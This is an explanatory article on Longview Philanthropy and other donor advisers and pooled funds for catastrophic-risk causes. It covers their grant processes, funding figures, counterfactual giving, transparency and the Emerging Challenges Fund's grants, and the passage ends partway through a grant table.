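# Longview Philanthropy and donor advising for longtermist and catastrophic-risk causes

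## What donor advisers and pooled funds do, and why some serve the far future

Donor advisers help wealthy people decide where to give. They research causes, introduce donors to people who work on them, recommend grants and later follow up on what the money did. Pooled funds suit people who have less to give or want less involvement. They collect money from many donors, and their managers choose the grants. Both services exist across philanthropy. A small group of organisations offers them to donors who want to reduce global catastrophic risks, which are risks of worldwide disaster, such as nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI). Some of these organisations started from longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists worry most about existential risks, which are risks of human extinction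 or of permanently ruining humanity's prospects.

### How a dollar reaches a grantee

Longview Philanthropy, an adviser with offices in Washington, San Francisco and London, offers donors who give more than $1 million a year private teaching on its causes, grant recommendations and reports on results. If a donor likes a recommendation, Longview's staff look into the proposed grantee's governance, confirm its legal registration and ask about any large changes ahead. The money may come from the donor's own foundation or from a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity where the donor pays in money, takes the tax deduction immediately and recommends grants later. If the donor has already paid into one of Longview's own funds, Longview makes the transfer itself. According to Longview, the grantee signs a letter confirming receipt and agrees to answer later questions, and staff check in regularly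 to ask whether the grant has made the world better, and how.

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in this field, has begun to offer a similar service to people who give over $250,000 a year. It describes "menus" of grants tailored to a donor's priorities, study sessions for donors with time to learn more, and help with choosing a legal vehicle and administering grants (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

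In a pooled fund the donor does much less. A member of Founders Pledge, an organisation for entrepreneurs who pledge money to charity, can send money from a donor-advised fund through the members' app, and anyone else can give through a donation website. Founders Pledge's *Our Funds* warns that donors cannot get a contribution back or move it to another account. The managers, typically members of the research team, compare the fund's balance with the available grants and often pay the money out within the year. Donors receive updates but do not vote on grants.

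Donors to a pooled fund rely on other people's judgement. An appeal for one of Longview's funds, *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, said that small donors would not need to look into an organisation's budget and record, or the odds that someone else would fund it, and that managers with cash in hand can act within days. The weakness is that such a fund depends on the people who run it, who may leave. When the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund decided to step back in 2026, they closed it instead of passing on the name. According to *Closing the LTFF*, the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, and a new team would have started with a reputation it had not earned.

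Research costs money whether or not a grant follows, and in this field other philanthropists cover much of that expense. The grant list of Open Philanthropy, Coefficient's former name, includes two general-support grants to Longview worth just under $20 million together, $16 million of it in October 2024. Giving What We Can, which runs a donation website, charges neither donors nor charities and relies on separate funding. Lightcone Commons, a grantmaking platform that opened in 2026, does charge, adding 5% on top of grants, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest by another such platform. An adviser funded by grants has less need to charge donors, but the arrangement is awkward for Longview because its job is to bring new money into the field, and the field's largest funder helps pay its salaries.

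### The argument for the far future, and the doubt about results

The argument for far-future causes has three steps. If humanity avoids disaster, most of the people who will ever live are probably still to come. Few donors give for their sake. Money can reduce some of the dangers that would prevent that future. These steps correspond to the tests that Coefficient applies to any cause, which it calls importance, neglectedness and tractability. The philosopher Toby Ord writes in an endorsement on Longview Philanthropy's website that humanity may have "a vast future ahead of it" and that very little philanthropy takes its scale seriously.

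In a made-up example where the future could hold ten trillion lives, a grant that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion saves 10,000 lives in expectation. The argument for such a grant can look strong, because most grants of ordinary size could not be expected to save that many people living now. But the result depends entirely on the number of future lives and the reduction in extinction risk, and nobody can measure either.

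Donors can support many of the same grants without accepting the longtermist argument, since a pandemic or a nuclear war would kill people alive today. Founders Pledge describes its catastrophic-risk fund as protecting both people alive now and future generations.

On either view, doubt about results remains. Coefficient Giving reports that after a 2019 study found high lead levels in turmeric in Bangladesh and the food regulator acted, a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30%. By contrast, no survey can show that bioterrorism has become slightly less likely. Coefficient acknowledges that formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants is less illuminating for catastrophic risks, so its staff set intermediate goals and use judgement to compare and rank grants. It also finds that wealthy people often say they do not give more because they lack confidence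 that they can find outstanding opportunities, which is especially hard to provide for catastrophic risks.

Funders can at least measure progress toward intermediate goals. In 2019 Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to a summer programme, later named MATS, that prepares people for careers in AI safety. Its first cohort had five fellows. Coefficient's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts recent cohorts at around 100 and cites the programme's own report that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in the field. The programme has succeeded at training people, but the alumni count doesn't show how much safer it has made AI.

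Funders often defend such bets as hits-based giving, accepting that most grants will achieve little because a few may achieve a great deal. The reasoning seems right, but the approach makes failure hard to detect, because a portfolio whose successes are still to come looks just like one that will never have any.

### Where the organisations stand in late 2026

Natalie Cargill, a barrister, founded Longview Philanthropy in 2018. It is growing. Manifund counted 37 staff on November 1, 2026, and reports that Longview directed over $75 million in 2025 across all its causes. Its Frontier AI Fund and Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund are open to large donors. Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* (2026) announces that its public fund of that name, which any donor could join from August 2022, has stopped taking new donations and will make one last round of grants.

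The Long-Term Future Fund began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity in the movement that tries to work out, from evidence and argument, how to do the most good. The fund closed in August 2026, and its managers are spending the remaining money. EA Funds, the charity's grantmaking arm, replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which has a new team and a narrower remit. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, work on biosecurity and nuclear weapons now qualifies only where it overlaps with AI.

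Founders Pledge still runs both of its funds in this area. Its *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports that its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund directed over $1 million to projects on the risks of advanced AI in that period. Its Patient Philanthropy Fund invests donations now to give more, or better, much later.

Giving What We Can assesses charity evaluators and funds rather than individual charities, and directs donors to those it trusts. From 2023 its Risks and Resilience Fund relied on two of them, the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, so both closures affected it at once. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) reports that staff approached eight possible replacements for evaluation in 2026, and only one, Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund, was available and ready. Some or all of what donors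 give from October 2026 will therefore be held until a new set of evaluations finishes in early 2027. Small donors can still give to several open funds, but Giving What We Can has not yet vetted any of them.

### One large funder and everyone else

Small donors lost those options in a year when total funding rose steeply, with the largest share of the increase coming from Coefficient Giving. The organisation grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. For most of its history it worked mainly as outsourced staff for that foundation, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). By 2025 other donors had become a core part of its work, but outsiders still took its old name, Open Philanthropy, to mean Good Ventures. That November it changed its name and turned its programmes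 into funds that other donors can join. In 2025 it directed over $1 billion across all causes, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures.

Its spending on catastrophic risks has grown faster than that total. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and a pace of over $1 billion for 2026, with $352 million in August alone. Biosecurity commitments rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million by September 2026. Catastrophic risk is still only part of what Coefficient funds. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, puts its commitments to GiveWell's global health recommendations at $4.5 billion for 2026 through 2028. For comparison,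 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* gives a best guess of under $5 billion for all philanthropic money for AI safety up to mid-2026.

For AI safety alone, Manifund compares the main funders. The last two rows below add up its entries.

| Funder | Who is behind it | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Tuna and Moskovitz | $409M | $1,000M |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
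| Longview Philanthropy | The donors it advises | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | Over a dozen donors in several countries | no figure | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, joined in 2026 by Moskovitz | $35M | $64M |
| Seven smaller funders | Various, including the Long-Term Future Fund and its successor | $32M | $138M |
| Total | | $566M | $1,852M |

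On these figures, Coefficient supplied about 72% of the money in 2025 and will supply about 54% in 2026. The decline is probably real, but the 2026 figure is uncertain. Longview's $200 million comes from hiring materials that it has since taken down, and the OpenAI Foundation had published no list of its AI grants by November. Some money is also counted in two rows because funders give through one another. Coefficient's own figure for 2025 is lower than Manifund's because the two define the field differently.

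The rows are also less independent than they look, because Moskovitz provided $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. The FTX Future Fund, a rival of comparable ambition, collapsed with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022.

### What a gift adds when a larger funder stands behind it

With one funder this large, a smaller donor has to ask what would have happened without their gift. The difference the gift makes is its counterfactual impact, which can be much smaller than the amount given.

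Without a donor's gift, a project that needs $100,000 would get $60,000 from a large funder and nothing from anyone else. If the donor gives the full $100,000, the large funder sees no gap left and gives nothing, so the gift adds only $40,000 to the project. The other $60,000 replaces money the large funder would have given. This is called donor displacement, when one donor's gift leads another funder to give less to the same project.

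The large funder still has the displaced $60,000 and will presumably spend it on something else. If the donor thinks the next project on that funder's list is just as good, the gift loses no value. If the donor thinks it is half as good, the gift was worth $40,000 plus half of $60,000, or $70,000 by the donor's own estimate. In general, the loss is the displaced sum multiplied by the fraction by which the donor discounts the funder's next choice.

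Giving What We Can made a similar argument in *Emerging Challenges Fund*, its page for the fund's donors. It told them that major funders would often respond to the fund's grants by giving less to the same organisations. It thought this was good because it freed money for other longtermist projects, but added that donors with different values might disagree. A longtermist who trusts Coefficient can largely ignore this displacement, but someone who chose the fund because they care about nuclear weapons, and who doubts its other causes, has more reason to worry.

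GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* describes two donors, Alice and Bob, who are each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. If Alice learns that Bob will fill it, her best option is to give that charity nothing, and the same holds for Bob. Donors therefore have a reason to hide their plans from each other.

One remedy is "splitting," in which the large funder promises to fill a fixed share of the gap each year and leaves the rest to others. A small donor's extra dollar should then add a full dollar. *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016) argues that this can fail when unfilled gaps carry over from one year to the next ("funging" is the field's slang for displacement). Suppose the gap is $200,000 and the funder always pays half. It pays $100,000 this year. If nobody pays the rest, $100,000 carries over and the funder pays half of that,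 $50,000, next year. If a small donor pays the rest now, the funder saves that $50,000, so half of the small donor's gift has displaced the funder's money.

These examples assume that the large funder is short of money, but in September 2026 Coefficient Giving said that its main constraint was staff time. If its staff would never have considered a project, a gift to that project displaces nothing from Coefficient and may add its full amount. If a gift does displace Coefficient's money, the freed $60,000 goes back to an organisation without enough staff to spend it well, and may go unspent for a while. So a second adviser is probably most useful when it finds projects that Coefficient has not examined, and least useful when it tops up established grantees such as Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory for which Coefficient's staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years.

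## Longview's advice to donors giving over $1 million a year

Longview Philanthropy is the obvious candidate for that second adviser. In Manifund's comparison, it moved more money for AI safety in 2025 than any funder except Coefficient. Its staff look for funding gaps others have overlooked, according to *Longview Philanthropy*, a profile on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site. Their success at finding these gaps is harder to establish because most of the work happens in private.

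### From Effective Giving UK to Longview

Before founding Longview, Natalie Cargill practised law at Serjeants' Inn Chambers in London and worked with the United Nations Human Rights Council (Longview Philanthropy, *Natalie Cargill*). Longview was originally called Effective Giving UK (Karnofsky 2019, footnote in *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo*). Gunther (2019), in *Meet Ben Delo, the billionaire philanthropist*, described it as a nonprofit consultancy led by Cargill and Liv Boeree, a champion poker player. Longview now lists Cargill alone as founder.

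The best-documented early client is Ben Delo, co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. A childhood friend introduced him to William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a founder of the effective altruism movement, who referred him to Effective Giving. By June 2019 Delo had worked with Effective Giving for over a year. In that time he gave to 80,000 Hours, an AI safety centre at Berkeley, pandemic research at Johns Hopkins and Oxford, and a study of how people understand the effects of nuclear weapons. He also provided the first money for MacAskill's new research foundation, Forethought. In April 2019 he signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise by very rich people to give away most of their wealth. Gunther reports that he was the first signatory to focus that promise on preventing human extinction.

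Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, credits Effective Giving with helping Delo settle on the long-term future as his top priority. Effective Giving also set up a partnership in which Delo would give Open Philanthropy about $5 million a year at first for longtermist grants. The plan fell through after legal charges against Delo, and Open Philanthropy never received any of his money. It had already told a few grantees that he was paying part of their grants, and Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna covered his share.

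An adviser like Longview can have its largest effect before any grant, when a donor is still choosing a cause. But it is hard to say how much of Delo's giving to credit to Longview, since he had already met MacAskill. The largest gift Longview had arranged also came to nothing because of one man's legal trouble.

Simran Dhaliwal is now Longview's chief executive and Katie Hearsum its president. Longview Philanthropy's *About* no longer lists Cargill, the former president, among the leadership. Longview used to be two separate organisations, one British and one American, each with its own board. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Organizational Structure*, it is now an American public charity with a British subsidiary.

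### How Longview meets donors

Longview asks readers of the EA Forum to introduce it to rich people they know, and promises to follow the introducer's lead on how to approach them. It also hosts dinners for groups who already know one another, with a presentation on AI and time for questions. It held one for finance professionals in December 2024 and another for employees of a technology company in February 2025. Donors who want more can join a series of lessons with experts or attend a residential summit, and there are invitation-only meetings of philanthropists and specialists. In 2025 the nuclear team organised a summit for Giving Pledge signatories and their peers.

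Cargill gave a TED talk in April 2023 and has spoken on the BBC, at Web Summit, a large technology conference, and to several family offices, which manage the wealth of single families. Longview's website has endorsements from Toby Ord, the New Yorker writer Michael Specter, the former US assistant defence secretary Andy Weber and Stacey Kline, who runs Otto Intelligence. Ord and Weber are well placed to judge the causes, but their praise is weaker evidence about the advice, since neither explains how Longview's grants compare with what a donor would have done alone.

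Taryn Jensen, one of Longview's three advisory board members, manages relationships at the Giving Pledge. Longview reports that three donors it connected with the Pledge went on to sign. It doesn't name them, but Delo may be one. The other two board members, Louis Salkind of the Bright Horizon Foundation and the investor Luke Ding, are philanthropists themselves, but serving on the board doesn't show that they are clients.

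Apart from Delo, the public knows little about who takes Longview's advice. Longview does not disclose how many donors it advises or how much each gives. Many donors presumably prefer this, because a published name attracts requests for money. But outsiders cannot tell whether the total comes from thirty people or three. This matters because, as Delo's case showed, a total that depends on three fortunes can disappear quickly.

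### From longlist to grant

According to Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking*, Longview's staff first choose a field where solving the problem would have a huge impact, progress can come quickly, and others neglect the problem. They then look for narrower areas within that field where money has the most effect. Before COVID-19, for instance, they looked for projects on faster ways to produce vaccines.

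Next the research team and outside experts draw up a longlist of projects, and staff investigate the most promising in two stages. They first write down the questions the decision depends on, including what the largest effects are likely to be, what premises the case rests on, what would happen without the grant, how competent the people are, how cost-effective the project is, and how it might fail or do harm. They then try to answer those questions and any new ones, settle the budget and make concrete predictions.

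If at least two staff members then regard the opportunity as exceptional, Longview recommends it to donors. This rule suits hits-based giving, because requiring everyone to agree tends to screen out unusual projects. It also becomes looser as an organisation grows. In early 2025 the AI team had two grantmakers, so if both had to agree, either could block a grant. The team now has ten members, so two could get a proposal recommended even if the other eight thought it ordinary. That may be fine if the eight can argue against it, but the published rule gives them no veto.

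The donor receives a written report that gives the reasons for the grant, the best case against it, and why Longview recommends it anyway. The report also includes numerical predictions, such as the probability that the grantee will reach a given outcome, and a plan for tracking progress. Once the donor agrees, staff carry out the legal and governance checks and arrange the payment. At later check-ins, they ask how the grant has performed against their expectations, whether it changed their minds about that kind of work, and whether they would make it again. A renewal requires a new investigation.

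### One grant, step by step

In 2023 Longview recommended $110,000 for Harvard professors Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas. They work on interpretability, the study of how an AI system's internal workings produce its outputs. Some of the reasoning is available because the money came from the public fund later called the Emerging Challenges Fund.

Interpretability is an understandable choice of field because it is part of AI, one of Longview's priority causes, and because in 2023 researchers could explain very little about why the strongest systems behaved as they did. Giving What We Can's *AI interpretability research at Harvard University* cites earlier work that Wattenberg contributed to, on how networks store information in their neurons.

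The central premise is that understanding AI systems better is one of the more straightforward ways to make them safe. Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund* (2023) reports that the people involved have a strong record and excellent references from other experts. The budget would go mainly to a computer cluster and graduate students, and possibly to postdoctoral researchers.

The public account leaves out much of what Longview's process requires. It contains no estimate of what would have happened without the grant, no case against it and no prediction. A sceptical donor would want to know whether two professors with excellent references could have raised $110,000 elsewhere, and might also ask whether methods that work on small models would work on large ones, and whether the findings would help companies build stronger systems as much as safer ones. Longview's list of questions covers all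 of these, so staff presumably had answers. Longview did publish this kind of reasoning for another grant in the same round, $100,000 for a biosecurity project at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which it said was probably the most promising work there that would otherwise lack funding.

### What an outside evaluator found

*Evaluation report* (Townsend, 2023), written for Giving What We Can, is the fullest outside check on Longview's private reasoning. Longview gave Townsend partial or full access to the reasoning behind six past grants or investigations, along with internal process documents and a list of its advisers.

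Townsend described two of the grants without naming them. The first went to a technical project that another funder had referred to Longview. Staff consulted two independent experts and the previous funder, checked references, and made later payments depend on the first year's results. Townsend looked for missing considerations and faulty inferences and found no significant ones, but he lacked direct experience in the area and had to take most of the key premises on trust.

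The second grant was several years old and went to an organisation that several funders wanted to support. This can create a giver's dilemma, in which each funder waits for another to pay. Longview had a formula for its share that was meant to avoid this, but the formula was blacked out in the copy Townsend saw. Longview had also made forecasts for the grantee, and Townsend found from public information that the grantee had performed at or above the level they implied. His one complaint was that the assessment of the people involved contained nothing negative.

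Other files contained less detail. Forecasts were optional, and Longview told Townsend that it checked them only when it renewed a grant. This is a serious weakness because it can hide overconfidence. Suppose staff give each of ten grants a 70% chance of success and only five succeed. If they renew and check only those five, the record shows five successes out of five, and the forecasts appear too cautious when they were actually too optimistic. The check-in questions Longview now publishes suggest it has become more systematic since 2023, although asking how a grant performed against expectations is less strict than scoring every forecast.

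Longview also had no fixed bar for grants and no common measure of benefit. Staff roughly ranked the available projects, considered whether to save the money or pass a project to another funder, and then funded the best. They argued that a formal bar would take time better spent on finding grants, and that with so few grants they could keep the comparisons in their heads. Townsend found this persuasive, and Longview said it would reconsider if the number of grants rose. Longview supported more than 50 projects in 2025, so the argument is now weaker.

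His overall verdict was favourable, and it deserves some weight because he saw documents that ordinary donors cannot see. He also acknowledges the evaluation's limits. Giving What We Can had started the fund under review, asked Longview to run it and written its public reports, and both organisations belonged to the same legal entity at the time. The researchers had about ten working days per organisation and limited expertise in catastrophic risk, and they saw only one proposal that Longview had considered thoroughly and then left unfunded. The evaluation is therefore decent evidence that staff follow a careful process when they do a full investigation, but it is weak evidence about results and almost no evidence of how selective Longview is.

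### How much money, and for what

Longview put its 2025 total at over $50 million for more than 50 projects, an average of roughly $1 million each. Manifund later put it at over $75 million, which may include gifts from the last weeks of the year, when many American donors give for tax reasons. About $60 million of the larger total went to AI safety, leaving at least $15 million for everything else, including the nuclear and biosecurity programmes.

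Going further back or breaking the money down in more detail is difficult because, as Giving What We Can notes, many of Longview's recommendations are not public. Tax records are of limited help, because a gift from a donor's private foundation appears in that foundation's filings with nothing to connect it to Longview, and a gift from a donor-advised fund appears under the charity that holds the account. Impala's *Longview Philanthropy USA Inc*, a commercial profile, lists only five grants by Longview's American charity, the largest of them $219,000 to the research organisation Rethink Priorities. The list evidently omits most of the giving Longview has influenced.

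Longview's AI grantmaking team grew from two people in early 2025 to six by the end of that year and ten in late 2026. Longview has also supported animal welfare, global health and academic research on how to set priorities, but its two grantmaking programmes today focus on AI and nuclear weapons.

The total Longview has "directed" includes each gift in full, however much Longview influenced it. A donor who had never heard of AI risk and gives $5 million after a year of lessons has probably changed course because of Longview. Longview has less influence on a donor who already meant to give $5 million to AI safety and asked for a list of places to give.

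### The service for donors giving over $100,000

Longview Philanthropy gives donors of more than $1 million a year a long education and a tailored plan, on any of its causes. In 2025 it also began to advise people who give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety and already accept the case for it. These donors get a call with the chief executive or a grantmaker, who then matches them with existing recommendations, and they can join a private fund. The new service costs little to run because the research already exists. Longview still describes its largest donors as its core focus.

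Longview argues that some funding gaps are unusually valuable for new donors to fill. The largest funders may be unwilling to pay a project's full cost. Some projects can accept money only from donors in a particular country or industry, and others need a wider range of supporters. For example, opponents may dismiss a policy group as the mouthpiece of one billionaire. Raising $200,000 from ten unconnected donors would pay for the group's work and weaken that criticism, whereas the same sum from the billionaire could make the problem worse.

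Longview suggests that gifts to such gaps can be worth several times as much as more money from existing donors. That seems possible, but the multiple depends on the project. Coefficient may have left a gap because it faces a real constraint or because its staff judged the project weak, and a donor on an introductory call can't easily tell which.

### The Frontier AI Fund

Many of these donors can use the Frontier AI Fund, a pooled fund that Longview opened at the end of 2024. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*, the fund raised $20 million between December 2024 and September 2025 and paid $11.1 million to 18 organisations, an average of about $617,000 each. The grants supported research, engineering, advocacy, communications and efforts to bring people into the field.

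Donors had therefore put in nearly $9 million more than the fund had paid out, which is not alarming after nine months. Longview wants cash ready for urgent projects and for new organisations that no one else has funded yet. The published summary does not name any of the 18 recipients. Longview offers the full report to people considering a gift of over $100,000, so journalists, rival funders and smaller donors cannot check the fund's choices.

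### The Digital Sentience Fund

A smaller private fund pays for work on whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally, and on what society should do if they might. It grew out of the Digital Sentience Consortium, which Longview set up in May 2025 with two other funders, The Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures. Zach Freitas-Groff, the Longview economist who manages the fund, announced the consortium in *Digital sentience funding opportunities* (zdgroff, 2025). The consortium offered research fellowships, career-change fellowships, and grants for applied projects.

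Freitas-Groff argued that only a few dozen people worked on these questions full-time, while companies might be about to create large numbers of systems whose nature nobody understands. Early decisions could last, because later systems may descend from today's models and because laws and institutions change slowly. Because so much was unknown, the consortium would try a variety of approaches and see which worked. After the consortium's first round closed, about $2.5 million in vetted proposals remained unfunded, according to Granted AI's *Digital Sentience Fund*, a copy of Longview's appeal on a grant-listing site. When Longview launched the fund, it asked donors to pay for these proposals.

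One commenter on *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* endorsed the Frontier AI Fund but not this one, and called the view weakly held. The commenter wanted to prevent AI systems from seizing control and, if they don't, to make the far future go well. They thought good grants are chosen by starting from one of those goals and working backwards to what someone should do now. They expected the fund to pay instead for a mixture of philosophy, experiments and general recruitment.

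Freitas-Groff replied that the fund also aimed to make the long-term future go well, as long as the work bore fairly directly on the wellbeing of AI systems. The commenter's preferred projects would rank near the top of Freitas-Groff's own list. They disagreed about recruitment. Freitas-Groff thought it was one of the best ways to achieve the fund's goal, while the commenter thought it was worth roughly nothing because newcomers would study whether current AI systems are conscious and how to treat them better in the short run. The commenter expected them to ignore the question of what kinds of minds might eventually fill the universe, and thought nobody could steer them towards it later.

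Another reply argued that the minds people build in large numbers will depend on a political decision, and that studying near-future systems helps prepare for it by building a research community with a good reputation, useful relationships and some agreed norms. The commenter admitted not knowing what people should do now, but still expected those who start with the far future to make better progress.

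The disagreement depends on whether people who enter the field through near-term questions later work on long-term ones, which no one has yet measured. The commenter also assumes that only the long term matters. A donor who thinks today's AI systems might suffer has a reason to fund near-term work even if it never influences the far future. Longview Philanthropy's *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview*, from 2026, shows Freitas-Groff's priorities moving towards how society should respond to AI systems that have moral status, or that people believe have it. He also asked for more research on whether an AI model could experience things as good or bad, and on how accurate a model's reports about itself are. Applications closed on July 24, 2026.

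### Who pays for the advice

Longview does not charge donors, so other funders pay its staff. Its EA Forum profile lists Open Philanthropy, Martin Crowley, Tom Crowley, Likith Govindaiah, Justin Rockefeller and Rafael Albert as funders, along with unnamed private philanthropists and foundations. Rockefeller has also sat on the board of Longview's American charity. In July 2022, an earlier version of the profile listed $15 million from the FTX Future Fund and $500,000 from Open Philanthropy.

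Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has since become Longview's largest supporter on public record. By late 2025, its database had ten entries for Longview, which the table groups by purpose.

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| General support, October 2024 | $15,961,273 |
| General support, four earlier grants | $4,020,258 |
| AI policy work at the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries | $770,076 |
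| Free research and education on giving | $595,426 |
| Nuclear security grantmaking | $500,000 |
| Two events on far-UVC light, which can kill airborne germs | $225,000 |
| Support for two researchers | $122,057 |
| Early work on a film project | $57,500 |
| Total | $22,251,590 |

About 90% of the money is general support, which Good Ventures' *Longview Philanthropy* describes as covering operational costs. Open Philanthropy first set the October 2024 grant at about $15.2 million and later added almost $800,000.

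If Coefficient's October 2024 grant covers two years and Longview moves $50 million in each, Coefficient pays roughly 16 cents for every dollar moved. If half of that money would have gone to equally good projects anyway, Coefficient pays 32 cents per additional dollar. Both figures understate the full cost because other donors also pay for Longview's operations. The grant still looks reasonable on these assumptions, but it wouldn't if nine-tenths of the money would have gone to equally good projects anyway, because each additional dollar would then cost $1.60.

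Coefficient has a reason to want Longview to succeed even if Coefficient never influences its recommendations, because more donors make the field less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna.

### Private reports and public scrutiny

Longview sends reports on its private funds directly to donors, which it says allows it to support "higher-variance, ambitious, or confidential projects". The case for confidential projects is strong. A public account of a biosecurity grant could reveal a weakness to a malicious reader, and a report that criticises a grantee's director could damage that person's career. If Longview had to publish everything, staff would probably write blander reports, and donors would no longer see frank arguments against each grant.

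Publicly describing a high-variance project, such as a grant with a 10% chance of success, may be embarrassing if it fails, but it isn't dangerous. Open Philanthropy made many risky grants, and in 2019 Karnofsky promised that it would keep publishing its grants in a public database, even when a partner's money was involved. Longview could publish the name and amount for most of the Frontier AI Fund's 18 recipients without revealing anything sensitive, though this would tell readers less than a full report.

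Secrecy also limits outside checks on Longview's work. Its staff write the case for a grant, the case against it and the predictions, and later judge how it went. The readers are donors, many of whom came to Longview because they lacked the time or knowledge to evaluate grants themselves. Townsend's evaluation is the main exception, and he finished it a year before the Frontier AI Fund opened. Even the public fund's reports left out the case against each grant, and Townsend mostly blamed Giving What We Can, which wrote the reports. The public fund is now closing, and the three funds that Longview offered to large donors in its post on 2025 all report privately. They cover frontier AI, digital sentience and nuclear weapons.

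Longview could narrow the gap without naming anyone. It already attaches numerical predictions to many grants, so it could publish how often events it rated 70% likely happened. It would first have to require forecasts for all grants and check the ones on grants it chose not to renew.

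## The Emerging Challenges Fund, 2022 to 2026

Longview ran one fund that was open to any donor and published its grant reports. It opened in August 2022 as the Longtermism Fund, became the Emerging Challenges Fund in November 2023 and closed to new donations in 2026. In four years it granted a little over $3.5 million, far less than Longview's private clients give, but it left the fullest public record of how Longview chooses projects.

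### A fund for people new to longtermism

Giving What We Can started the fund because it expected longtermism to reach a much larger public. William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* was about to come out, and in *Announcing the Longtermism Fund*, Townsend, Sim and Kit (2022) thought that donating would be the easiest way for many people to act on longtermism. Giving What We Can handled the publicity, and Longview chose the grants.

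The founders thought the Longtermism Fund could, in the best case, grow as GiveWell had. GiveWell was moving hundreds of millions of dollars a year and had drawn more than 100,000 donors. By its first round in December 2022, the Longtermism Fund had 295 donors and just over $175,000, according to Giving What We Can. By August 2023 it had raised more than $750,000 from 598 donors.

The founders planned to make grants about once a quarter, but by December 2022 the plan was to report every six months. The second report came out two months late, and Giving What We Can apologized. From 2024 Longview reported once a year.

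In November 2023 Longview took over the whole fund, including the reports, and renamed it. Townsend said the handover happened because Giving What We Can had begun to evaluate other organisations' funds and could not credibly judge one that it also promoted. He did not explain the new name, and he told donors that the grantmaking would not materially change.

The fund's description changed more slowly than its name. In April 2024 Giving What We Can still described it as safeguarding "the long-term future of humanity". A later version of its page on the fund refers to "global security risks from emerging technologies", which a donor can worry about without any view on the far future. The new name was therefore most likely chosen to appeal to donors who don't hold longtermist views, though neither organisation said so.

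### The two extra tests

Longview applied its usual standards to every grant, and the fund added two tests. A project needed a legible theory of change, meaning that Longview could explain publicly, in a way a wide range of donors could follow, how the work was supposed to reduce the risk. Longview also considered whether the project would benefit from having many donors instead of one or two.

At launch, a project could qualify by meeting either of the two tests. By late 2025, according to *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, every grantee had to pass the first, and grantees "often, though not always" passed the second.

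The first test rules out confidential work, which Longview can support through its private funds, and many projects whose value only a specialist would see. For example, the Long-Term Future Fund once paid $6,000 for a month-long review of research on in-context learning, which is how language models learn a task from examples in their instructions. The grant may have been a good one, but it would be hard to explain to someone who had just read a popular book on longtermism. The Longtermism Fund preferred established organisations and took no applications at launch, so a small group that Longview had not noticed had no formal way to ask for money.

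Nuño Sempere, commenting on the launch announcement, worried that the best opportunities might be the ones that are hard to explain. Another commenter, Linch, replied that skilled grantmakers could recognise such projects and pass them to other funders. An EA Funds staff member agreed that these projects already had good funding options, such as the Long-Term Future Fund and a programme financed by FTX. Townsend partly agreed with Sempere, saying that some of the Long-Term Future Fund's small grants might do more good per dollar, but he dropped that view after studying both funds in 2023.

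The reply was sound in August 2022, but it depended on other funders continuing to operate. FTX collapsed that year, and the Long-Term Future Fund closed in 2026. Leaving difficult projects to other funders does little harm only as long as they have money to support them.

Sempere also asked about expertise, since none of the fund's listed managers seemed to have much background in AI or biosecurity. Townsend answered that in those fields the fund would rely heavily on the knowledge of others, including Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund. That was sensible, but it meant the small donors' fund would partly reflect the judgement of the large funders it was supposed to complement.

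### The grants, round by round

The table lists every grant from 2022 to 2024. The causes come from Giving What We Can's list for the first two rounds and from each grant's stated purpose after that. Some projects also received money from other Longview donors.

| Round | Recipient and purpose | Cause | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2022 | Center for Human-Compatible AI: graduate students and other researchers | AI | $70,000 |
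| Dec 2022 | SecureBio: scientists, an air-cleaning trial and a policy unit | Biosecurity | $60,000 |
| Dec 2022 | Rethink Priorities: research on existential risks | General | $30,000 |
| Dec 2022 | Council on Strategic Risks: nuclear policy and fellowships | Nuclear | $15,000 |
| Aug 2023 | ARC Evals, now METR: tests for dangerous abilities in AI models | AI | $220,000 |
| Aug 2023 | Harvard University: interpretability | AI | $110,000 |
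| Aug 2023 | Nuclear Threat Initiative: workshop on deterring state biological weapons | Biosecurity | $100,000 |
| Aug 2023 | Center for Communicable Disease Dynamics: part of a director's salary | Biosecurity | $80,000 |
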